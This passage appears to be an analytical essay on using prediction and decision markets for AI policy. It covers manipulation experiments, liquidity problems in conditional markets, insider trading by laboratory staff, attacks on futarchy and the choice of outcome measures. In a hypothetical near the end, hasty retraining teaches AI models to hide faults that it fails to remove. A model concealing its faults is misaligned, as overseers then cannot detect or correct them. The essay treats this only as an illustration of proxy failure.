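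Deck and colleagues then ran an experiment that favored manipulators. Eight traders each received a private clue, right two-thirds of the time, about whether a share would be worth 100 or nothing. Observers who could not trade watched the market and invested according to how likely they thought each outcome was. In 16 of the 20 rounds, the market also included a manipulator who knew what the share would be worth and held a third of all the money. She earned nothing from trading, only a payment that rose with the amount the observers invested in the wrong outcome.

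In the session without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all eight clues. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was close to zero, and inexperienced observers tended to back the wrong outcome. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, so losses would have done little to deter them. They took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The other traders' offers still contained some information, and the most successful observers used it. The experimenters ran each version only once, with one group of eight traders, so an unusual group could explain part of the difference.

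Neither experiment used refunds. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports one that did, but its traders had no stake in the decision beyond their bets. The experiment used two urns, each holding either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. Traders knew the contents and bet on whether a ball drawn from each urn would be black. A computer drew from one urn and refunded the bets on the other. When it always chose the urn with the higher price, traders could gain by steering it towards the urn where they had the most profitable bets, as with the two software developers.

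Teschner and colleagues found that some of the 398 people who traded alone manipulated the prices. The worse urn ended up with the higher price in 21.8% of rounds when prices determined which urn the computer drew from, compared with 17.4% when it drew from both urns and manipulation was pointless. They found no significant manipulation among 186 people who traded in pairs, and concluded that a second trader eliminates it.

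In rounds where manipulation was profitable, lone traders' combined pricing error was about 8 points higher when the computer followed prices than when it chose at random. For pairs, the estimated difference was −0.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +9, so the results are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one among lone traders.

A lottery that favoured the higher-priced urn did not reduce manipulation, and it made the computer choose the worse urn 40% of the time. This result isn't evidence against Chen and colleagues' remedy, which involves dividing payoffs by the odds, because that step does not appear in the experiment's description.

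Manipulators may also wait to trade until it is too late for anyone to respond. Teschner and colleagues mention the American Civics Exchange, which awarded monthly prizes based on prices at a deadline. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, so the exchange switched to a random closing time. In decision markets, Hanson's remedy for selection bias is to announce when the decision will happen, but then manipulators also know when to trade.

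### When suspicion is enough

Even an accurate price is useless if nobody trusts it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders and four managers. In every round one of three states was true, and the traders together had enough information to work out which. They traded one contract for each state. The managers saw the prices and voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. Each manager earned 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it didn't, and earned 100 under the status quo.

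In eight of the 14 rounds, two of the traders were promised 1,000 points if the managers chose a policy that those two traders knew to be wrong. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were active. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active.

| | Highest price was on the true state | Managers voted with the highest price |
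|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% |

When managers wrongly suspected manipulation, their votes were worth 237 points a round, compared with the 374 they could have earned by always following the highest price. When manipulators were active, the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 points they would have earned by always choosing the status quo. Following the highest price would still have beaten the status quo on average.

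If a market shows a high risk from a laboratory's next model, the laboratory can suggest that a competitor bought the result, which is cheaper than trading to change the price. Choo and colleagues recommend controlling who may trade, partly because decision makers who know about the controls may trust the prices more.

### How long does a false price last?

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested manipulation outside the laboratory, on 817 ordinary Manifold markets. They randomly pushed each market's price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5, or left it alone. This put the two pushed groups about 10 points apart. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

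Prices recovered faster in busy markets. After a week, other traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% where another forecasting site, Metaculus, had the same question and 23% where it did not, though this difference was only weakly significant. A follow-up on 110 markets that paid out in a currency convertible to dollars also found lasting effects over about a week. Moving one of those prices by 4 points cost $15.72 on average.

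The persistence may come from traders who treat the price as evidence. In a simple version of Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader who begins with the estimate π and sees the price p revises her estimate to

λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ is the weight she gives to the price. In the release example, the laboratory holds the price at 4 cents and she begins with 8%. If λ is 0.5, she moves to 6%, and her expected profit from opposing the laboratory falls from 4 cents per contract to 2. If λ is 1, she doesn't oppose it at all.

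A 5-point push also looks plausible. Traders might have corrected a 40-point push much more quickly.

### Why do the results differ?

In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment, manipulators bore their own trading losses, and each would have preferred that the others pay for the manipulation. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, manipulators worked one at a time and lost nothing by trading badly. A laboratory with $20 million at stake would bear its own losses, but they could be so small compared with that sum that it would behave much like the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment.

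The other traders' knowledge also matters. In the 2006 experiment, the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price. At a racetrack, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the odds recovered within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the odds recovered partly because bettors already roughly agreed on the horses' chances. On Manifold, many people had less information besides the price.

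Traders in an AI market could easily guess that a laboratory wants the risk of its own release to look low. But few outsiders can estimate that risk for an unreleased model, so traders would probably infer it from the price, even though the laboratory's own trades had shifted that price. The laboratory could also move the price cheaply if the market were small.

None of the experiments described here combines refunds with an outside stake. Teschner and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment, run by two of them, that did, and it also found manipulation. The failure of manipulation in ordinary markets is therefore a poor reason to trust a conditional market on a laboratory's release.

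### How a proposer can raise the price

Someone who writes a proposal can also design it to do well in the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, examines this problem in asset futarchy, where an organisation whose owners hold a tradable token accepts a proposal if the token's price is higher conditional on acceptance than on rejection. The post's hypothetical examples require a difference of at least 2%.

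In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that the organisation doesn't need. A token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. The proposer buys tokens conditional on acceptance at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents each. He profits if others sell him fewer than 25 million. They may sell far fewer, because an owner who sells gives up her tokens if the proposal passes, and she may prefer to keep them and tolerate a little waste. This limit on selling wouldn't affect contracts on AI incidents, since people could bet either way without owning anything first.

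A second proposer offers to do useful work that would cost him $180,000, for which the organisation would pay him $300,000. If his proposal is accepted and he skips the work, each token he bought at $1.02 is worth only $0.99, so he loses 3 cents per token. If sceptics sell him 4 million tokens, he loses $120,000 by skipping the work, which is less than the $180,000 he saves, so he skips it. If they sell him 10 million, he would lose $300,000, so he does the work and the tokens are worth what he paid. An AI company that promised a monitoring programme in return for permission to release a model could make the same calculation.

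Vagueness can keep sceptics away. Suppose a proposer asks for $750,000 for a package whose terms are confidential, and it is really worth $150,000. A sceptic who sells a million tokens conditional on acceptance expects to gain $26,000 if the package is bad, but to lose $60,000 if the hidden terms are good. If she puts the chance of good terms at 40%, her average result is

0.6 × 26,000 − 0.4 × 60,000 = −$8,400.

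She doesn't trade, even though she thinks the package is probably bad. AI companies often have respectable reasons to keep security measures secret, so a vague safety plan might not look suspicious.

A proposer can also exploit selection bias. For example, a $600,000 advertising campaign might have a 20% chance of including a deal that makes it worth $1.2 million, and otherwise be worth $100,000, for an average loss of $280,000. If news about the deal will come out during trading, traders will expect the campaign to be accepted mainly when the news is good, so the price conditional on acceptance will mostly reflect those cases, and the campaign may pass.

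In the last attack, a supplier wants $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its existing support if the organisation refuses. Rejection now lowers the token to $0.965, while acceptance lowers it only to $0.99, so the proposal passes. The prices are correct, but following them rewards the threat. An AI company could likewise threaten to move its research abroad if a licensing law passed, which would make the law look worse than it would without the threat.

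The post's defences include short selling, enforceable contracts and random decisions. Somebody also has to reject vague proposals and threats before trading begins. The post concludes that a secure system needs trusted reviewers, who could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's. Its author knows of no other defence that would work, but doesn't prove that none exists.

A commenter thought that traders would punish these attacks more severely. If a proposal that wasted 1% or 2% of an organisation's value passed, he would value the token 5–10% lower, because similar proposals would probably follow. Someone replied that this could help, but pointed out that the extra discount is largely selection bias, so using random decisions to remove the bias would also remove much of the protection.

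For AI policy, a regulator could review proposals and decide which ones reach the market. That seems manageable, since legislatures already screen bills, but laboratories would then have a reason to lobby the regulator as well as to trade.

### Laboratory staff as traders

The people best able to correct a false price often work for the laboratory. In the earlier release example, a model had a 30% risk of causing an incident if it had a serious fault and a 2% risk otherwise. The price was 2 cents because traders expected the laboratory to hold back a faulty model. That price could mislead a board if a director wanted to overrule the safety team.

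Suppose a director wants to release the faulty model anyway, and a tester who has seen the fault may trade. She can pay 2 cents for a contract that is worth 30 cents if the model is released and is refunded if it isn't. If she thinks release is 80% likely, she expects to make about 22 cents per contract, and her buying pushes the price towards 30. If she thinks it is only 5% likely, she expects to make 1.4 cents and may not bother. Her incentive to trade is therefore strongest when the laboratory is most likely to release a faulty model, which supports Hanson's advice to let insiders trade just before a decision. But she makes no profit if her warning stops the release.

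A laboratory might forbid an employee who has seen the results to trade, partly to avoid embarrassment and partly because competitors and attackers would learn from a sudden price jump from 2 cents to 30 that the model had a serious fault. The laboratory could run a private market for staff who are allowed to see the results, but legislators and the public would then learn nothing from it. If it bans all staff from trading, their knowledge can still influence the decision before the price reflects it, which brings back the selection bias.

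Bans are also hard to enforce where accounts are anonymous. The news site ForkLog reported on researchers who identified 1,950 Polymarket accounts that traded just before significant events and then stopped. Some had bet on Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro's fall shortly before the United States announced its operation to capture him. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice charged a serviceman whom it suspects of using classified information to bet on Polymarket. Good timing alone doesn't prove inside knowledge, since among many gamblers some will be lucky. But outsiders who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, which makes the price easier to move.

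Staff can also influence the outcome they bet on. An engineer who pays $1,200 for 10,000 incident contracts at 12 cents gains $8,800 if an incident occurs. Few people would cause a disaster for $8,800, but she might delay a repair or, if the contract pays on reported incidents, report a borderline failure. An engineer who bets against incidents has a reason to prevent them, but also to hide them. A director who controls the release can trade on her own decision before she announces it.

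A laboratory could reduce these temptations by registering every trader and limiting how much each may bet. However, the limit would restrain honest testers as well as dishonest engineers. With b at $10,000, raising the price from 2 cents to 30 costs $3,365. If each trader could bet only $500, one tester could raise the price to only about 7 cents, and reaching 30 would take seven testers.

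## Why do conditional markets attract so little trading?

A trader who spots a mistake in a conditional price usually earns very little by correcting it, even with no limit on her bets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI training is paused and an incident occurs, and buyers get a refund if there is no pause. It trades at 50 cents, and she has good reason to think it is worth 54. In an ordinary market, she would expect to make 4 cents on each contract. If the pause has only a 10% chance, she expects to make 0.4 cents, because the exchange will refund her nine times out of ten.

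Meanwhile the exchange holds her 50 cents. If the market takes two years to settle and she could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, waiting costs her

50 × (1.04² − 1) = 4.1 cents,

which is ten times her expected profit. She would break even only if the price were wrong by about 41 cents. Interest aside, she would have to put $5,000 into the market to make an average of $40, which won't pay for much research.

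Conditions this unlikely are normal for AI policy. In June 2026, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of 13% for a contract on whether xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. A market conditional on that pause would have offered traders about an eighth of the usual profit.

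Fees discourage trading further. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a post about the play-money site Manifold, notes that the site keeps its fees when it refunds a bet. A 1% fee on 50 cents is half a cent, which is more than 0.4 cents. The post describes a 2024 market on Kamala Harris's chance of winning the presidency with each possible running mate. Someone had pushed the figure for Gretchen Whitmer, who was very unlikely to be picked, down to 38%. The writer raised it to 44%, Harris's overall chance, by betting 140 mana (less than 20 cents in real money), and expected to get back all but about 3 mana. Manifold's politics newsletter then devoted four paragraphs to Whitmer, citing her price as evidence that she was a strong candidate.

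A contributor to the newsletter wrote in reply to *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* that conditional markets can still be useful, especially if the condition has more than a 25% chance of being met. At 25%, a trader who corrects a 4-cent error earns one cent on average. That may be enough to attract traders if the market settles within weeks, but not if it takes two years.

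### Why the less likely option can look riskier

The exchange can refund some bets early. In the licensing example, it can refund the with-law bets on 1 January 2028 if there is no law by then, while traders whose bets stand have to wait until the end of 2029. Early refunds reduce the cost of tying up money, but that cost still differs between the two sides of a bet. At a price of 12 cents, someone who bets that an incident will happen ties up 12 cents, and someone who bets against it ties up 88.

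This can make a useless law look harmful. Suppose that trading starts on 1 January 2027, the law has a 25% chance of passing, and everyone knows that there will be no incident with or without it. An automated market maker opens both markets at 50 cents. Traders bet against an incident until they would do better with a savings account that pays 4%. With these dates, they stop at about 20 cents in the with-law market and about 12 cents in the without-law market. The with-law price stays higher because bets in that market are less likely to stand, so the law appears to raise the risk by about 8 percentage points.

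### What interest payments can fix

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for selected long-running markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the rates as 3.25% on Kalshi and 4% on Polymarket. At 4%, the trader in the pause market loses nothing by waiting and keeps her expected profit of 0.4 cents. At 3.25%, she still forgoes 0.8 cents, twice that profit. If she would otherwise buy stocks with an expected return of 10% a year, she forgoes about 6 cents even when the exchange pays 4%.

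A loan can also remove the cost of waiting, if the exchange lets her borrow back her 50 cents at the rate she can earn elsewhere. Her stake is fairly good collateral, because she loses it only if the pause happens and the bet then fails, which has about a 5% chance. But the exchange would still have to charge for that risk or ask for other collateral.

Maresca tested interest payments with ten traders run by a language model, each with $10,000 and a private clue about the true probability of an event. The traders could also invest in a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca ran 100 sessions of each version.

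| | Settles in 4 days, no interest | Settles in 2 years, no interest | Settles in 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Total trading | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

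Paying interest removed about 83% of the extra error and brought most of the money back, but left the gap between buying and selling prices much wider than in the four-day market. The extra error was only 0.7 points before interest. Maresca's theoretical benchmark predicted about 6 points, and an earlier study of real trades on the exchange Intrade found biases of 5 to 11 points in markets with more than 100 days left. Part of that difference may exist because distant real events are harder to forecast, whereas the simulated traders had equally good clues in every version. The simulated traders also had only one market to trade in, and it had no condition attached. A human trader can choose among thousands of markets, most of which will pay more than 0.4 cents for correcting a 4-cent error.

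Real prices show that traders want compensation for waiting. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. It traded at around 96 cents for months. From contracts whose outcomes were nearly certain, they estimate that traders required an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. These contracts tended to be more underpriced the longer they had left to run, and adjusting for the required return removed 48% to 88% of that tendency.

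Prices of nearly certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi, as one would expect if interest helps, although the two exchanges differ in many other ways. Gebele and Matthes also warn that paying interest only on selected markets could draw money away from the others, because a trader can hold both sides of a rewarded market and collect 4% at little risk. They don't yet see this clearly in the data.

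### Too many markets for too few traders

Every extra option or condition spreads the same traders more thinly. Suppose a laboratory has 60 willing traders and three release options, and each trader follows one market. Each option gets 20 traders on average. If the laboratory also makes each market conditional on whether a competitor releases first, the average falls to ten, and another yes-or-no condition reduces it to five. A Manifold user who proposed rewards for trading in quiet markets claims that the site's prices become reliable somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, and that in many markets it is hard to attract five.

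Even when a sponsor gives every market the same subsidy, traders have less reason to study the ones whose conditions are unlikely to be met. With the liquidity parameter b at $100, the security researcher who moved the with-law forecast from 12% to 20% expected to gain $2.59 if the law was in force. Since the law has a 25% chance, her analysis is worth 65 cents on average. If the law had a 5% chance, it would be worth 13 cents.

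The sponsor could make up for this by dividing b by the probability of the condition. For a law with a 5% chance of passing, that means setting b at $2,000 instead of $100, which raises the sponsor's maximum loss 20-fold.

### How much trading do AI questions get?

Nobody seems to have published a dataset that matches conditional AI markets with unconditional ones on the same outcome, so the best available comparison is between a few markets on Manifold. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* asks whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, under each of eight conditions. One is that an AI system has been shut down for seeking power. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* is conditional on a similar disaster. Without any condition, Manifold users can bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100,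 and Manifold has the same question for 2030. These are the figures for May and June 2026:

| Market | Conditional | Traders | Volume in mana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population below 5,000 before 2100, under eight conditions | Yes | 2 | 230 |
| Organisation responsible if AI wipes out humanity | Yes | 9 | 496 |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | No | 814 | 4.2 million |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | No | 1,105 | 7.3 million |

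The market with eight conditions has fewer than eight traders, so its prices, which range from 4% to 66%, reflect the opinions of one or two people.

Two conditional markets are a tiny sample, and the condition isn't the only reason for the difference. Human extinction is a famous question, and policy markets without any condition can have almost as few traders as the conditional ones. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, about rules for the most capable models, had seven traders in June 2026. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* had five in December 2025. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*, which concerned a proposal then before Congress, had 100. A market conditional on an obscure AI law would be held back by both the condition and the law's obscurity.

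Real-money trading is similarly concentrated. About 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sports. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, examined Kalshi and Polymarket for the magazine Asterisk (2026) and found 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion in trading. The average market had about $830,000, but a few famous questions account for most of the total, and the median rose only from $24,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Markets on AI had about $25 million in trading, on which company would have the best model on a certain date. Schwarz doubts that anyone choosing an AI regulation would learn much from these markets.

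More trading seems to improve accuracy in long-running markets. Schwarz found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate, but found no significant relationship among shorter ones. Most questions about the effects of an AI law would run for much longer than 90 days.

### How errors hide a small effect

A legislator needs the difference between two prices, and a difference is less precise than either price. If each price has a typical error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the typical error of the difference is

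√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points.

If a law lowers the risk by 2 points and the errors follow a bell curve, the two prices will be in the right order only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The legislator would have to average about 18 independent pairs of markets on similar laws to bring the error of the difference down to one point. She might find 18 such pairs for state rules on hiring software, but not for a treaty on frontier models.

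Errors that affect both prices equally cancel out. If traders worry too much about incidents in general, for example, both prices will be too high, but the difference between them may still be right. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error in the difference falls from 4.2 points to 1.9, which is still about as large as the effect.

When the condition is unlikely, linked shares have a different weakness, because a small error in a share's price causes a large error in the conditional price. In the licensing example, where the law has a 25% chance of passing, a one-cent error in the 3-cent "law and incident" share would move the conditional price from 12% to 8% or 16%. If the law had a 5% chance, the same error would move the conditional price by 20 percentage points.

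### Does a subsidy buy the right knowledge?

A sponsor could pay for more accurate prices, but most of the money may go to people who know nothing about the law. Suppose b is $1,000, both licensing markets open at 50%, and traders move them to the correct figures of 12% and 20%. The sponsor pays out $226 on average. A trader who knows only that the overall chance of an incident is 18%, and moves both prices there, collects about $222 of it. Only about $4 is left for someone who knows how the two cases differ. Even that $4 pays for information about the gap between the conditional probabilities, which might not be the effect of the law.

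The sponsor can avoid most of this waste by opening both markets at a good public estimate. If they open at 18%, the average payout falls to about $4, and all of it rewards knowledge of the difference. The sponsor could then make b about 50 times as large for the original average payout of $226, but its maximum loss would rise from $693 to nearly $90,000.

Someone may also know that a law would help without knowing how likely incidents are. A commenter on *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* asked whether a trader who knows only that one option is better than another can profit from it. The post's author replied that the trader can't guarantee a profit, but can make one on average by weighting her trades by the inverse of the market's odds for the decision, if she trusts those odds.

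In the licensing example, the market prices imply that the law lowers the risk by 8 points. A trader who thinks the true figure is 10 would sell four with-law contracts (1/0.25) for every one and a third without-law contracts (1/0.75) she buys. Her expected profit is then 2 cents, whatever the overall level of risk. But she has to stake $3.52 on the with-law side, and a year's interest on that sum is 14 cents. Few people would make this trade, even though the legislature wants the trader's knowledge.

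### Sponsored markets on the effects of AI

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) want AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists to pay for markets on what AI will do to the economy. They propose contracts on employment and wages one, two and five years ahead, settled with official US figures covering about 830 occupations. They also want contracts on AI capabilities. Students could then see which jobs traders expect to shrink, and governments could use the forecasts to decide which workers to retrain.

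Fradkin and colleagues argue that such markets don't exist because nobody wants to be the first to trade. A market with few traders has noisy prices and a wide gap between buying and selling prices, which keeps other traders away. Companies might have traded to insure themselves against AI's effects on the labour market, but so far they have shown little demand for such insurance. An outside sponsor could get trading started by offering to take both sides of each contract, at the risk of losing money, or by paying other people to post competitive offers. Fradkin and colleagues prefer the second approach, which Polymarket already allows. Traders would still risk their own money, unlike experts paid to answer a survey.

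Fradkin and colleagues don't know how much sponsorship would be enough and hope to find out by experiment. Contracts on employment and wages in 830 occupations at three dates would require 4,980 markets. If a sponsor ran each with its own logarithmic market maker, with the liquidity parameter b set at $10,000, it could lose up to $34.5 million. A reader worried that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market and a price that implies high confidence without adding any new information.

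These contracts are unconditional, so they avoid the problem of refunds, but a government can't use them to estimate what a policy would achieve. To learn whether a retraining programme would help bookkeepers, a sponsor would need a pair of markets for each contract, and the market for the less likely choice would again offer the smaller reward.

The best form of subsidy depends on how busy a market already is. *ParlayMarket* (2026) recommends automated market makers for markets on policy questions, which it calls "woefully illiquid". According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prediction markets tend to switch to matching traders' own offers once enough people take part, as Polymarket did.

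*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) uses a simulation to compare subsidies with better information. Making liquidity ideal before any other improvement raised the market's overall score by 0.37, while making information ideal first raised it by 0.09. When each came after all the other improvements, liquidity added nothing and information added 0.33. If real markets behave like the simulated ones, the sponsor of a quiet market would do better to subsidize liquidity before paying for research.

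### Combined shares, seed money and automated traders

Linked shares let traders use the same money for several bets. Suppose ten options each have a 10% chance of being chosen, and a trader finds a 4-cent error in all ten markets. With separate refunded bets at 50 cents each, she has to put up $5. With linked shares, 50 cents covers one bet on each option, because only one of the bets will count. Her expected profit is 4 cents in total, about equal to the interest she forgoes on 50 cents. She is as well off as in an ordinary market, provided she has a bet worth making on every option.

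Polymarket already does something similar for questions with several mutually exclusive answers. Someone who bets against seven of eight candidates is sure to win at least six of those bets, so the exchange can release $6 at once. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts stayed closer to $1 in these markets than in ordinary ones, and that the improvement was generally greater when there were more answers. This is better evidence than the comparison with Kalshi, because both kinds of market are on the same exchange.

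Linked shares could also attract people who want insurance. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* describes someone who would suffer if a particular option were chosen and turned out badly. A company that insures AI developers could buy "no law and incident" shares as insurance, without betting on what happens if the law passes. But the trades are hard to understand, and a commenter noted that none of the experiments so far had enough money for software that would help.

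Combining many conditions is also expensive, because an exchange that runs a separate market for each combination of events pays traders for the same information repeatedly. *LOPMM* (2026) explains that one logarithmic market maker covering every combination of M yes-or-no events can lose at most b × M × ln 2, the same as M separate markets on the events themselves. But it has to track 2^M combinations, more than a billion for 30 events. The design in *LOPMM* focuses on combinations of only a few events, and in simulated trading it lost little more than the M separate markets would have.

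A laboratory that wants its own staff to trade can give them the money. An employee given $500 that she can use only for trading loses nothing by leaving it in a slow market. But if she may keep a refunded stake as cash, the easiest way to get the $500 is to bet on the option the laboratory is least likely to choose, because that bet will probably be refunded. The laboratory could avoid this by making her use refunds in later markets, but she would still have little reason to spend time studying an unlikely option.

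Such small rewards might be enough for automated traders, because they can research a question cheaply. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024, and he says they beat most of the human traders even with the models of the time. He also thinks people may prefer to ask a chatbot directly. For an unlikely AI policy, a sponsor could do that for the price of a few queries, with no money tied up and no refunds. If most of the traders in a market were copies of one model, the model's mistakes about the policy's effect would show up in all their trades, and a larger subsidy would not correct them.

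## What outcome should a market on an AI intervention pay on?

Heavy trading is little use if the contracts pay on the wrong outcome. In the licensing markets, a referee can check whether an official investigation has blamed an AI system for a serious incident, and the contracts settle by the end of 2029. But a disaster in November 2029 won't count if the investigators report in 2030, and an official who dislikes the likely finding could delay the report past the deadline. A fault that causes a much worse accident in 2035 won't count either.

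A good outcome measure can be observed by a referee, settles soon enough for people to bother trading, resists tampering, and tracks what the decision maker cares about. The outcomes people most want to know about tend to fail at least one of these tests.

### Bets on extinction

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by 2050. A buyer gets nothing if humanity survives, and she can't collect if it doesn't because she will be dead. She can profit only by reselling the contract to someone more worried, who will have the same problem. Reversing the bet doesn't help, because a contract that pays $1 if humanity survives is worth as much to her as a safe bond. It pays in every case where she is alive to spend the money.

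Broader measures have the same gap. As Hanson acknowledges in his futarchy paper, any betting market's estimates are conditional on the market surviving to pay out. Suppose a pause on AI training would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, but would lower national welfare from 100 to 98 if humanity survives. Traders would compare 98 with 100, and the market would reject the pause. If extinction counted as zero, expected welfare would be about 97 with the pause and 90 without it.

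Hanson's remedy is to have officials estimate afterwards how likely the country was to be destroyed, and include that estimate in the welfare measure. If they judged that the period without a pause had carried a 10% risk of destruction, the contracts would pay on a welfare value of 90 instead of 100.

The remedy works in this example because everyone knows the risk in advance. If they don't, traders will still give too little weight to the worst cases. Suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 90% or zero, so the average is 45%. A contract that pays 90 cents if officials later find that the risk was 90% is worth only about 8 cents, because if anyone survives to be paid, there is a ten in eleven chance that the risk was zero. A sponsor could correct this by paying the odds, 0.9/0.1 or $9, instead of the probability. The price would then be 82 cents, which implies a probability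 of 0.82/1.82, or 45%. However, officials who mistook a 90% risk for 95% would pay out $19 instead of $9, and nobody could prove them wrong.

### Harms decades away

Traders get little reward now for predicting harms that would take decades to appear, since their money is tied up until the contracts settle. Hanson's proposed welfare measure makes this worse, because it averages over the indefinite future with a discount of a few per cent a year. At 3%, about 55% of the weight falls more than 20 years away.

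Hanson suggests defining each year's total as a combination of that year's welfare and the next year's total. A trader would then be like a shareholder who collects this year's dividend and then sells the share. When a reader doubted in September 2000 that markets could forecast 50 years ahead, he replied that stock markets already forecast "out to infinity", though he thought they arguably did worse over long periods. But a trader who foresees an AI disaster in 2045 can profit by reselling in 2030 only if other people have come to share her view by then.

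Paul Hewitt, who blogs about prediction markets, objected that nobody could accurately forecast 20 years of national welfare, especially since many new policies would be adopted in the meantime. Hanson answered in *Hewitt on Futarchy* that accuracy declines the further ahead one forecasts but never reaches zero, and that a market only has to do better than existing institutions, which also guess at long-term consequences.

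A single AI rule's effect on 20 years of national welfare may be much smaller than the ordinary noise in a market price. In his futarchy paper, Hanson accepts that most decisions are too small to detect this way. He suggests using the national measure to approve a general policy of judging individual decisions by narrower measures. For example, a market could judge a proposed stadium by its effect on the region. For AI, the narrower measure would probably involve incidents.

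### When the law changes the count

A market on incident counts settles quickly, but an intervention can change how many incidents people report as well as how many happen. Suppose there are 40 serious incidents a year and companies disclose a quarter of them. A law that makes reporting compulsory also makes companies more careful, so the number of incidents falls to 30, and companies disclose 80% of those. The number of reported incidents therefore rises from 10 to 24.

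| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 30 |
| Share that companies report | 25% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 24 |

Accurate traders would forecast 24 reported incidents with the law and 10 without it, so a law that prevents a quarter of incidents would appear to more than double them. Deciding by lottery whether to adopt the law wouldn't help, because a lottery removes confounders, but the law itself causes the extra reports. Since the law reduces incidents from 40 to 30, the two prices are in the right order only if it raises the reporting rate by less than a third.

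A law can also lower the count of reported incidents without preventing any. If it fines companies for each incident they report, they may report fewer.

Hanson's futarchy paper would stop markets from approving any proposal that substantially changes how welfare is measured. Applied to incident counts, this rule would exclude every law meant to collect reports. A better solution is to use a source that the law doesn't affect, such as death records or insurance claims. A sponsor could also hire auditors to test 200 randomly chosen AI systems every year, whether or not the law passes, and have the contracts pay on the failure rate. To make tampering harder, several teams could audit separately and the contracts could pay on the median result, as Hanson suggests for national statistics.

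### Share prices and harm to others

A company's share price avoids several of these problems. Anyone can observe it, it is expensive to fake, and it responds immediately to news about the distant future. These advantages help explain why Hanson's favourite example is a market on dismissing a chief executive.

But shareholders don't bear all the harm that a company does. Suppose releasing a model would earn an AI company $2 billion and cause an expected $5 billion of damage to other people, of which courts would make the company pay 10%. The total value of its shares would rise by $1.5 billion, although the release would do $3 billion more harm than good. Even if a company had to pay for all the harm it did, its shareholders couldn't lose more than the company was worth. If it was worth $100 billion, a disaster that cost the world $1 trillion would be no worse for them than one that cost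 $100 billion.

The writer Sunil Suri raised this kind of objection, complaining that markets ignore harm to third parties. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson asks critics to name an important harm that futarchy's prices would neglect. That is a reasonable demand for a national welfare measure, since voters can add whatever is missing. His futarchy paper even suggests giving people in other countries a 10% weight. A laboratory that makes decisions by its own share price can account for such harm only by subtracting an independent estimate of the damage it won't have to pay for.

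### Choosing by a proxy

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that requires AI companies to retrain a model within a week of any incident it causes. In the first year, the rule would reduce incidents from 40 to 25. But hasty retraining also teaches models to hide the faults it fails to remove, which raises the chance of an eventual catastrophe from 2% to 3%. An incident costs $10 million, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion.

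| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the first year | 40 | 25 |
| Cost of those incidents | $0.40 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Expected cost of a catastrophe | $2.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Total expected cost | $2.40 billion | $3.25 billion |

A market on first-year incidents would favour the rule, which saves $150 million in the first year and adds $1 billion to the expected cost of a catastrophe. In general,

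benefit to the goal = c × (improvement in the proxy) + e,

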